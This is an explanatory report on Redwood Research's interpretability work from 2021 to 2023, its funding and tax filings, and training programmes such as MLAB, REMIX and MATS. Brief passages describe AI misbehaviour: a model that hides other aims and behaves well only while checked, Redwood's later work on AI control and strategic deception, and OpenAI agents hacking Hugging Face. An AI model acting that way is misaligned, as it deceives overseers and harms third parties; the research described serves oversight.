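# Redwood Research and interpretability at independent AI alignment organisations

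## What independent alignment organisations are and what interpretability research does

Redwood Research is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies how advanced AI systems might act against the people who build them. In late 2021 it formed a team for interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model computes inside. The team devised a way to score such explanations and applied it to explanations from its own members and other researchers. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, published in January 2026, Redwood co-founder Buck Shlegeris and chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt recall that the scores looked "pretty unimpressive". By the middle of 2023 the organisation had given up this line of research. Redwood's work is the best documented case of interpretability research outside the large AI companies, because the people involved published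 their test and have spoken publicly about their regrets.

### Who does the work

Alignment research asks how to make an AI system do what its developers intend. An independent alignment organisation does this research but is not part of a frontier lab, meaning a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable models. These organisations are independent in ownership but can still have close contact with the labs. When Redwood took up interpretability, researchers at Anthropic showed it their unpublished results, and in the same period the two organisations competed for recruits. Researchers from labs and other organisations also write papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field's unsolved questions. The evaluation group Apollo Research put the review together for Schmidt Sciences,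 a philanthropic funder. Five of its 29 authors give Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their affiliation, and the rest come from nonprofits, universities, small companies and a fellowship programme.

Redwood and METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, are both grant-funded nonprofits. Philanthropists pay most of the salaries at such organisations. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. These nonprofits don't have to sell a product or satisfy a thesis committee, so they can spend a year on a hard question and then drop it. But their income doesn't rise when the research goes well, and they have to persuade a small number of funders again at each grant renewal.

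A fellowship programme such as MATS places early-career researchers with an experienced mentor for some months. The mentor may well work at a frontier lab. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for instance, takes MATS fellows. Fellows leave when the programme ends, so any continuity in the research comes from the mentors. University groups can keep a doctoral student on one subject for years, and they draw on university salaries and public research money. What they study depends on the supervisor, which was a limitation when Redwood began. Shlegeris remembers graduate students who were very concerned about AI systems taking over but whose supervisors were not.

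Some independent organisations are companies that sell interpretability, and Goodfire is the best known of them. Goodfire says its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Venture capital funds the work, and Goodfire published *Announcing our $50M Series A* in April 2025. Organisations of this type have the least secure independence. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's backers, and according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026), OpenAI looked into buying the company, which would have made it part of a frontier lab.

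### What outsiders lack

Frontier labs fund research from investment and sales, on a scale that no charity matches. Redwood started its first project with about six technical staff.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources. At Redwood, Greenblatt studied models with two to four layers, whereas commercial models have dozens or more. Findings from small models may not carry over to large ones, and Greenblatt includes this warning with his results.

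Access is the harder problem. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set by training, and only someone who can run those weights directly can read and change the intermediate steps of the calculation. Frontier labs mostly keep the weights of their best models secret and sell a service that takes in text and returns text, so outsiders work on models whose developers publish the weights. Some developers also publish their training materials. Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit research institute, described how Goodfire used the institute's materials to trace unwanted behaviour in a model, focusing on the stage of training that uses examples of better and worse answers. Outsiders could not do the same with a closed model unless the developer helped them.

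Outsiders have to negotiate for access to closed models. In 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four assessors (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside OpenAI under rules that define what they may see (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

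In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. METR had already asked for much more in August. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's requests include searches of the training data and experiments that leave out parts of the data to see how behaviour changes.

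### How a language model turns words into a prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For the text "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" (adapted from a question Amodei uses), a good model gives most of the probability to "Austin".

The model first splits the text into words or pieces of words and replaces each with a fixed list of numbers looked up in a table. The list is hundreds of numbers long in a small model and thousands in a large one. The model then works by adding to the list at each position in the text, so each list is a running sum.

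Layers do the adding, one after another. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that move information from one word position to another. A head compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each of them a weight, and adds information from the heavily weighted ones to the running sum. In this way the position of "is", a word that by itself reveals nothing about Texas, can receive information from "Dallas" and "capital". Each layer usually also contains a block of neurons, simple units that work on one position at a time and can combine what the heads have brought there. After the last layer, the list at the final position equals:

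starting list for "is" + outputs of all attention heads there + outputs of all neuron blocks there

The model turns this sum into one score per vocabulary word, then turns the scores into probabilities. This design is convenient to analyse because each component's contribution is a separate term in the sum. The components still depend on one another, because each takes as input the sum left by earlier layers, and an early change can alter everything after it.

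Loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a single word, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If "Austin" had a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. At 0.01 it is about 4.6, and at 1 it is zero. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss across an enormous quantity of text. Whatever procedure leads from Dallas to Austin is a by-product of these adjustments, and the developers neither write it nor know it in advance.

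The weights stay the same from one text to the next, but the activations, which are the numbers each part of the model produces while it processes an input, change. From activations, researchers try to work out which features, or properties of the input, the model represents. In Amodei's description of the Dallas question, the feature for Dallas sets off one for Texas, which together with "capital" sets off Austin. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a subset of the model's components, with their connections, that they believe carries out one such behaviour.

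The usual test of that belief is ablation, in which a researcher removes or replaces a component's activation and looks for a change in behaviour. Suppose that one attention head seems to bring "Texas" to the end of the sentence. The researcher can set its output to zero and see whether the probability of "Austin" falls and the loss rises. But the head may never output zero in normal use, and the model may then fail because later layers receive an unusual input, whether or not the head had anything to do with Texas. Resampling ablation reduces this problem by substituting the activation that the same head produces on another text. If that text is about Chicago, the answer should move towards "Springfield", but if it is about Houston, the answer should stay "Austin", because Houston is also in Texas. An explanation therefore predicts which swaps should make no difference, and Redwood based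 its test, causal scrubbing, on predictions of this kind.

### What counts as an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. Researchers in this field study how a model solves a whole class of problems. Other interpretability researchers build models simple enough for people to understand directly, or study which parts of a single input led to a particular decision.

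Under Sharkey and colleagues' demanding definition, people understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The work has three steps: divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Dividing the network is difficult because the obvious parts, neurons and attention heads, are often polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated features. Testing is difficult because an explanation can identify a real mechanism but leave out most of what the model does. Researchers use the word faithfulness for how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

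When Redwood entered the field, some of its leading figures had high hopes, and Greenblatt recalls talk of decoding entire models into code that a person could understand. Many researchers have since adopted more modest goals. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers apply lightweight tools to concrete safety problems without attempting a complete account of the model. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property of the input from the model's activations. A probe may work well even if nobody can explain how the model uses that property.

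### Why good behaviour was not enough

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason. Sharkey and colleagues cite an image model that recognised fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them up. Testing it on more photographs of fishermen with their catch would only have confirmed that it was accurate. In this case, a tester who suspects the problem can check for it without looking inside the model, by using a picture of a fish in water.

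Alignment researchers worry about a case in which no such picture is available. A model might behave well because training gave it the aims its developers intended, or because it has other aims and good behaviour serves them for as long as people are checking. The two would look alike in every test that the model could recognise as a test. Amodei compares relying on behaviour here to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them, though he allows that the answers may be worth something. His company sells AI models and hopes to gain commercially from interpretability, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance, but people without that commercial interest reasoned in the same way. Shlegeris describes the ideal as interpretability good enough for developers to check whether an AI was plotting against them, and to decline to deploy it if it was.

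The argument has become less pressing in one respect since 2021. Current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Greenblatt thinks reading these chains can show people roughly what the model is thinking, at least on problems too hard for it to solve without writing. He thinks this may not last, since future designs might reason in lists of numbers that no one can read. Alignment researchers would then need interpretability for the purpose that first drew them to it.

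### Redwood from 2021 to 2026

Redwood grew out of another project in mid-2021, when Shlegeris and several colleagues decided to run experiments on AI safety. They began with robust classifiers, programs meant to catch a model's harmful output even when people try hard to fool them. In late 2021 they thought this work was going well and split the organisation between it and interpretability. Shlegeris thought the new field was promising and suited his strengths, which he considered mathematical. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom the team often consulted, thought the plan was reasonable and suggested some first directions.

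In late 2022, Redwood got poor scores and began to doubt the method. Its staff still studied model internals in the first half of 2023, but now looked for problems where doing so would work better than methods that use only a model's behaviour. Redwood then turned to what it calls AI control, the study of how to limit the harm from models that may be misaligned, meaning they may have aims their developers did not intend.

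As of late 2026, Redwood Research lists its work as AI control, demonstrations of strategic deception by models, and advice to governments and to companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a joint report by METR and Redwood researchers, examines how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, were unpaid, and worked on terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information.

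## Grants, tax filings and staff counts

Open Philanthropy provided most of Redwood's money in its early years. It made four grants totalling $9.42 million in 2021, then gave $10.7 million in August 2022, intended to last 18 months, and $5.3 million in 2023, for a total of $25.4 million. Redwood had received or been promised $20.1 million of this before its staff began to doubt their interpretability method in late 2022.

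All of these grants were for general support, so Redwood could spend them on any work within its mission. It didn't need a new grant to start an interpretability team in late 2021, and it could move the remaining money to other research when it gave up interpretability in 2023.

An outside critique of Redwood from spring 2023, which the organisation saw in draft before publication, lists two other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $1.27 million. The FTX Future Fund promised $6.6 million, but its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022 and Redwood never received the money. The promised grant was about half of what Redwood spent that year.

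### The cost of Constellation

These totals overstate what Redwood had for research, because part of the money went to running a shared office. During these years Redwood managed Constellation, a workspace of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley. Staff from Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center and several other organisations worked there alongside Redwood's own. Open Philanthropy was also a tenant and paid Redwood for the space it used.

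By the critique's estimate, Constellation took about $7 million of the $21 million Redwood had received by then, and Redwood's own operations took the other $14 million. If the $12.8 million Redwood spent in 2022 was split the same way, about $8.5 million went to research and administration. That amount paid for both interpretability and the work on robust classifiers. Interpretability probably cost Redwood several million dollars that year, but no public document gives a figure.

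### Income, spending and reserves

US charities file a yearly return, Form 990, with the tax authority. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* gives the main figures from Redwood's returns for 2021 to 2024. Net assets, which are what an organisation owns minus what it owes, are used here as a rough measure of reserves.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90 million | $2.34 million | $11.56 million |
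| 2022 | $12.05 million | $12.76 million | $10.85 million |
| 2023 | $10.04 million | $12.59 million | $8.30 million |
| 2024 | $0.02 million | $2.92 million | $6.50 million |

Contributions over the four years totalled $35.3 million. Open Philanthropy's general support and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant made up $26.7 million of this. The other $8.6 million came from unidentified grants or donors, since US law lets most charities withhold donors' names from the public copy of a return.

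Redwood reported income of only $22,060 for 2024, but it had entered the year with $8.3 million in net assets and spent less than a quarter of what it had spent in 2023. A grant-funded charity's income also varies widely from year to year, because accounting rules generally require it to record a firm promise of several years' funding in the year the funder makes it. The 2024 figures don't quite reconcile, since subtracting the year's deficit from the opening net assets leaves $5.4 million, about $1.1 million less than Redwood reported. Charities can record some adjustments outside income and spending, which may account for the gap.

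Two changes probably explain most of the fall in spending. First, Redwood's accounts seem to no longer include Constellation. In 2023 three of Redwood's managers drew part of their pay from a related organisation, and by the end of 2024 Redwood's liabilities had dropped from $3.7 million to $63,000, as one would expect if someone else had taken over a large office. Second, Redwood lost researchers. Four of the five highly paid technical staff listed in the 2023 return left between June and November. These dates fit the end of the interpretability work in the middle of that year, though tax returns don't include reasons for departures.

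Headcounts vary with the definition. Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, another compilation of charity data, lists 38 employees for 2022, whereas according to the 2023 critique, research staff had fluctuated between 6 and 15 over the previous two years. Both figures can be right, because the larger one includes office and administrative staff. Form 990 also asks for everyone who held a job at any time in the year, so high turnover raises the count.

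Redwood's income has since recovered. It received $1.1 million in 2025 for collaborations with outside researchers, according to Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and it supplies much of the money that Coefficient Giving directs. A far larger commitment followed in 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts Redwood's grant at $36 million, while Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years. The $36 million may be one year's share, since it is about half the larger sum, but neither source explains the difference. Coefficient Giving's figure averages at least $35 million a year, which is more than Redwood spent in total from 2021 to 2024. The money is for expanding Redwood's current research, which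 no longer includes an interpretability programme.

### How many people work on interpretability

According to an estimate posted online in September 2025, organisations working on technical AI safety had about 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs), up from about 300 in 2022. One FTE is one person's full-time work. The list puts each organisation in a single category, with ten under interpretability. Of these ten, Anthropic has 40 FTEs and the other nine have 82 in total.

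Only 27 of those 82 people work at organisations like Redwood, which depend on grants and are not part of a university. The nonprofits Transluce and Timaeus have 15 and 8, and Simplex and Decode Research have 2 each. Companies employ 38 people. Goodfire has 29, more than the four grant-funded organisations combined, while Tilde has 5 and Guide Labs has 4. The other 17 people work in two university groups, 12 in David Bau's at Northeastern University and 5 in Max Tegmark's at MIT.

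The count is useful only for rough proportions. All of Anthropic's safety staff appear under interpretability, although many of them do other safety research. All 30 of Google DeepMind's FTEs are in a miscellaneous category, even though the company has an interpretability team. The comparison of 40 people at the labs with 82 elsewhere could therefore be wrong in either direction. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another, which inflates the total of 620 but not the interpretability figures. The compiler found organisations with the help of an AI search tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. Readers also objected that the method misses academics who do relevant work but belong to no organisation with "AI safety" in its description.

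The yearly review that lists "pragmatic" interpretability as a research agenda estimates how many people work on each agenda, wherever they are employed, which avoids the problem of single categories. The table below covers six agendas in which independent organisations or university groups are prominent.

| Agenda | Aim | Prominent groups | FTEs | Funders named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Split a model into circuits and describe what each computes | Goodfire, David Bau's group | 100–200 | None |
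| Developmental interpretability | Trace how a model's internal structure forms during training | Timaeus | 10–50 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
| Representation geometry | Find the shapes in which a model arranges information | Simplex | 10–50 | Astera Institute, Coefficient Giving, academic groups |
| Causal abstraction | Check whether a model carries out a proposed algorithm | Goodfire, Stanford researchers | 10–30 | Academic groups, Google DeepMind, Goodfire |
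| AI explanations of AIs | Build tools in which AI systems explain other AI systems | Transluce | 15–30 | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, individual donors |
| Heuristic explanations | Turn explanations into formal objects that predict rare, extreme behaviour | Alignment Research Center | 1–10 | None |

The ranges are wide, and the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. Adding up the rows would also double-count researchers who work on several agendas. Even so, the lower estimate for reverse engineering alone, 100 people, is higher than the other count's total of 82 for all interpretability organisations except Anthropic. Academics and people at organisations with another main subject probably account for much of the difference.

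Labs and independent organisations both work on some of the larger research agendas. The reviewers estimated that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents work on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, and described its funders as roughly everyone. Transluce's individual donors include OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, so wealth from the labs already pays for some independent research.

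### Larger sums in 2026

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It expects the 2026 total to exceed $1 billion and committed $352 million in August alone. These totals don't list interpretability separately, and the organisation's largest AI safety grant shows why separating it would be difficult.

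That grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that does rigorous theoretical and experimental alignment research. Timaeus, the developmental interpretability group, merged into Resolution in June 2026, so some of the money will pay for interpretability, though it is impossible to say in advance how much. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, some of it for grants to other researchers, and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

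Timaeus started with a six-month project. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* reports that it received $143,000 in August 2023, $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund later that year, and grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. The initial $143,000 came from individuals to whom Manifund, a charity platform, had given small budgets to distribute as they saw fit. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses.

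Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, invites proposals for research on interpretability and the risks of AI. The directory *Funding* listed two such calls in March 2026. One, a pilot programme in interpretability, offered $300,000 to $1 million for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in language models. The other offered up to $5 million for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI. Universities also compete for this money. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026) describes a seminar at which Ohio State University introduced its faculty to four open calls from Schmidt Sciences.

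Government funding has been smaller so far. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international grant programme, in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The institute has since announced the first 60 recipients and another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million for all kinds of alignment research. Public bodies in Britain and Canada back the programme, as do philanthropies and companies including Anthropic.

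Goodfire's $50 million venture capital round was about twice the general support that Open Philanthropy gave Redwood over three years, and the purchase that OpenAI explored would have cost more than $5 billion. Goodfire's investors expect a return, unlike a charity's donors.

### Planning around one main funder

A research organisation takes on costs that last longer than most grants, such as salaries for people who expect to stay, and it may sign a lease. At the end of 2022, Redwood's net assets would have covered about ten months of spending at that year's rate, and the 18-month grant from August was already running. It would have needed new money during 2023 to stay the same size, whatever its research had found. By the end of 2024, its net assets were more than $4 million lower but would have covered 27 months of spending, because Redwood had become much smaller and no longer had most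 of its staff.

When an organisation has one main funder, a single refusal can force this kind of cut, and the decision may rest with very few people. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do AI safety grantmaking, and at Coefficient Giving a typical grant needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An organisation that depends on those two people has a strong reason to learn what they think of its plans. Redwood knew its funder unusually well because an Open Philanthropy chief executive sat on its board. Outside reviewers criticised this as a conflict of interest.

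Organisations also get money faster when they have few people to convince. Resolution had $160 million confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for another new institute, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving also encourages organisations to propose larger budgets for computing and salaries, because it thinks that they need time to expand and that money is worth more to them now than in two years. A young organisation could hardly raise such amounts from a dozen cautious donors. But it must then keep paying the higher salaries, and few other funders could take over the cost. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start, and Resolution hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources once it has results.

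FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and fieldbuilding, relies less on any single funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main funders behind the organisation's 2025 commitments. If one of them withdrew, FAR.AI would have to cut back but would still have income.

Coefficient Giving, the main funder, argues in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that efforts to reduce AI risk are badly underfunded and that additional donors would make for a more effective coalition. It has also attracted more donors itself. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before, across all the causes it supports. An organisation seeking a grant from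 this money still makes a single application to a single staff, so more donors give it a second chance only if some of them make their own grant decisions.

Separate funders may still run short of money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied up in AI. If so, a crash in AI company valuations would shrink both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving. Chen asked roughly five well-informed people how likely a fall of about 80% within two years was. One passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher. Another thought the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding could be worth less if AI had stalled. Even if that holds for the field as a whole, an organisation would still have salaries to pay. Redwood had already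 lost one donor's pledge when FTX, the business behind it, failed.

Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projected that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on what those companies are worth. Chen notes that Anthropic has since gone public, but it is still uncertain how much of the new wealth its shareholders will give away, and to whom.

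### What the sums leave out

Some funders treat later grants as a measure of success. In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund values its early support for Timaeus as if it had bought shares in a start-up. By this calculation, the first $143,000 had grown 53-fold to $7.6 million by the time of the Resolution grant, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had distributed through its whole programme. Manifund published the calculation while raising money for that programme. The method measures how much later funders were willing to pay, so the result doesn't depend on whether Timaeus had learned anything about how models develop.

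Grant size is also a poor guide to how much other researchers will use the results. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, received its first funding, a $2,500 grant, in July 2023. Manifund reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia's tools. Redwood's tax return for 2022 shows $12.8 million in spending. That year its researchers tested their explanations with causal scrubbing and the explanations scored badly, but the return doesn't include that result.

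## How interpretability teams and training programmes are organised

In 2022 Redwood organised its interpretability work in two ways. A salaried team developed one ambitious method over the year, and in the winter a short programme brought dozens of newcomers to Berkeley to apply it. Elsewhere, fellowships match newcomers with mentors, and small groups form around a single theory or tool. One nonprofit closed its interpretability programme, and some of the researchers took their work to a company.

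### A salaried team with one method

At its largest, Redwood had about 15 researchers, or 20 with interns, and only some of them worked on interpretability. According to the 2023 critique, junior and mid-level research engineers there earned $150,000 to $250,000 a year. Academic researchers in the area earned about $40,000 to $50,000, and comparable industry jobs paid $200,000 to $500,000. Redwood often hired people on trial before offering them a permanent job. Such trials usually last weeks at similar organisations, but some at Redwood lasted months, and the critics knew of one that lasted four.

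Redwood's staff had little experience running machine learning research. Paul Christiano, who sat on its board, and Jacob Steinhardt, an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had much more, but they advised only part-time.

Much of the team's effort went into software. Redwood's library represented a model's calculation as a graph in which each point is an operation, such as one attention head, and each line carries numbers to the next operation. Researchers could rewrite the graph, for example to feed a head's output on one text into the calculation for another. Greenblatt also used custom code to split a model's output into terms, first for the effects of individual words, then for the effects of words in combination. The terms for larger combinations involve huge multiplications, and reducing the computation enough to run them was difficult. Greenblatt now thinks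 he spent too long on infrastructure and then couldn't take the approach very far.

Redwood published only part of what it learned. By spring 2023 it had two conference papers, one on interpretability. Many other results appeared only on the Alignment Forum, a website that few researchers outside the AI safety community read. Most of Greenblatt's interpretability work was never released.

Redwood's interpretability work lasted about a year and a half. Its first paper on AI control, which followed, took about four months with an average of two or three people working on it. Greenblatt attributes the speed partly to having very few people in charge of everything, so nobody waited for anyone else. Shlegeris thinks working in parallel also helped, and they were lucky to find a problem that was easy to study. A small team wasn't enough by itself to make the work fast. The follow-up paper took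 16 or 17 months, and for part of that time only one person worked on it full-time.

### MLAB, a three-week course

Redwood also trained people it didn't employ through its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which taught programmers to build and study neural networks. The organisers planned to invite about 20 people to the first run, from 3 to 22 January 2022 (Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*). According to Buck and Nadeau (2022), *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, 28 took part ("Buck" is Shlegeris's username). Shlegeris later recalled that the course took place in December 2021 with about 40 people, but 40 was the number of places planned for the second run, in August 2022.

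Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and also had lectures and reading. In the first week they wrote a simple version of PyTorch, the software library that most researchers use to build neural networks. They also built an image-recognition network from its basic operations, loaded a trained model's weights into it, and tried interpretability techniques on it. In the second week they did the same for two language models, BERT and GPT-2, and trained them further on new text. The third week covered training across several processors, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and more interpretability. Those who stayed for an optional fourth week did their own projects.

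Shlegeris believed that people learn faster by building many small things than by reading papers or reproducing a whole paper at once, because they find out sooner whether they have understood. He had attended a coding bootcamp at 19 and wanted to recreate its atmosphere, where someone nearby could always help a student who was stuck. Some participants were surprised by how little of the main curriculum was about alignment. The organisers reasoned that alignment research on real models requires mostly the same skills as other work on them.

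MLAB was an effective way to recruit. Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first run, and a fourth participant turned down an offer. About two thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start a job immediately. If the offers went to the other participants, nearly half of that group received one. Other organisations benefited too. Someone from ARC Evals, the group that became METR, wrote in response to the 2023 critique that Redwood's programmes and hiring process were ARC Evals' largest single source of staff, accounting for three employees and two people on trial. The writer disclosed being socially close to Redwood.

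Shlegeris thinks that perhaps most MLAB participants now work on AI safety, but he accepts that many would have done so anyway. Redwood had chosen them from a much larger number of applicants, and the selection favoured people who already wanted to work on alignment. Redwood has no plans to run MLAB a third time, but the organisers of ARENA, a later training programme, based their curriculum partly on MLAB's.

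### REMIX, a month of research with newcomers

The Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX) was meant to produce research. In its autumn 2022 call for applications, Redwood Research expected to accept 30 to 50 people for at least a month, mostly in December and January. Applicants didn't need experience in interpretability, and Redwood offered to pay for participants' time, travel and housing. The 2023 critique gives the same range for attendance, so its figure may be based on the plan rather than a count.

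Redwood thought it could manage so many newcomers because it had just developed causal scrubbing. Until then, its staff had expected research by a large group to be unreliable, since nobody had a clear standard for judging explanations. Causal scrubbing could reject a bad explanation automatically, though it couldn't confirm a good one. Participants could explore a model however they liked, but Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious work they submitted for internal review.

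The first week was a course in Redwood's methods, with a plan for each day:

- On Monday, participants learned to use Redwood's software to read the outputs of attention heads and to replace them.
- On Tuesday, they reproduced known results about induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.
- On Wednesday, they applied causal scrubbing to the induction heads.
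- On Thursday, they repeated some of Redwood's tests on a small model that checks whether every opening bracket has a matching closing one.
- On Friday, they reproduced part of Redwood's study of how GPT-2 small, a language model released by OpenAI, chooses between two names in a sentence.

Participants then worked in small groups. A group would choose a behaviour, usually of GPT-2 small, look for clues about how the model produced it, propose an explanation and test it, then make the explanation more precise and test it again. Participants also read and criticised each other's findings. They didn't need to bring research plans, because Redwood's staff would direct the work by default.

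In the call, Shlegeris said he suspected that Redwood had so far explained only behaviours that were unusually easy to explain, and that more examples of the same kind might soon stop being informative. He estimated that the research would be worth its cost, but he distrusted that estimate and justified the programme partly by the training it gave and the practice Redwood would get in running a large project.

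The 2023 critique's main complaint was that many REMIX projects had too little mentoring and failed in ways that experienced researchers would have foreseen. The critics based this on conversations with unnamed people and didn't list the projects, but Redwood's plan gives some reason to believe them. Redwood wanted some participants to arrive early, stay for about two months and give research advice to the others, so newcomers would have been learning from people with only a few weeks' more experience. Causal scrubbing couldn't make up for the lack of mentoring, because a bad score showed that a group's explanation was wrong or incomplete but not what to try next.

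REMIX supported a paper on finding circuits automatically and gave its participants experience they could use elsewhere, but it came too late for Redwood. Greenblatt recalls that the staff were already much more pessimistic about interpretability before the programme began, and within about six months Redwood had left the field. Redwood Research describes the winter of 2022–23 as the programme's first run, but a second would have required a confidence in the method that the organisation no longer had.

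### MATS and the mentored fellowship

MATS began with a shortage of mentors too, but it has since added them faster than fellows. Its first full-scale programme had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, or between four and five fellows per mentor (MATS's *Summer 2022*). MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors. The largest cohort so far had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or little more than one fellow per mentor (MATS's *Summer 2026*). Mentors' time is still limited. Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq, two interpretability mentors at Goodfire, offer fellows one or two hours of individual meetings a week (MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*).

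A MATS fellowship lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and some fellows can continue for another six months or more. MATS ran its first autumn cohort in 2026, as part of a move from two cohorts a year to three. The programme paid each fellow in that cohort $5,000 a month and provided another $8,000 a month for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel.

MATS invited applications for summer 2026 in alignment, interpretability, security and governance, and added a biosecurity track for the autumn cohort.

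MATS counts more than 215 research publications from the past four years. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers one group of fellows who stayed for the extension. Three quarters of them published a paper, a forum post or code. Within five months, 61% worked on AI safety full-time and another 22% did some safety work. But only 6% had joined a technical safety organisation, while 33% did independent research, 22% were studying for a doctorate and 17% had found no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. The percentages are consistent with a group of 18 people, in which case the 6% is one person.

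One fellow from that group co-founded Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Another former fellow, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research. In a testimonial that MATS uses to attract applicants, he says Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without the programme.

Larger surveys give more favourable results. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The total of 78% is close to the 75% that MATS now gives for pre-2026 alumni working in alignment, transparency and security. Survey figures may be too high, however. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, warns that participation was voluntary and that the most engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. MATS, like MLAB, also had a strict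 selection process that picked people who already had good prospects.

### Small groups with one theory or one set of tools

A fellow has about three months to produce a result, which is too short to develop a theory. Timaeus, the developmental interpretability group, started with six months of funding but stayed independent for almost three years. In groups as small as Timaeus, which has eight people, or Simplex, which has two, everyone can know the theory well enough to judge a colleague's work, so the group has less need for an automatic test like the one Redwood relied on for REMIX. But if the theory is wrong, the group has little other research to fall back on.

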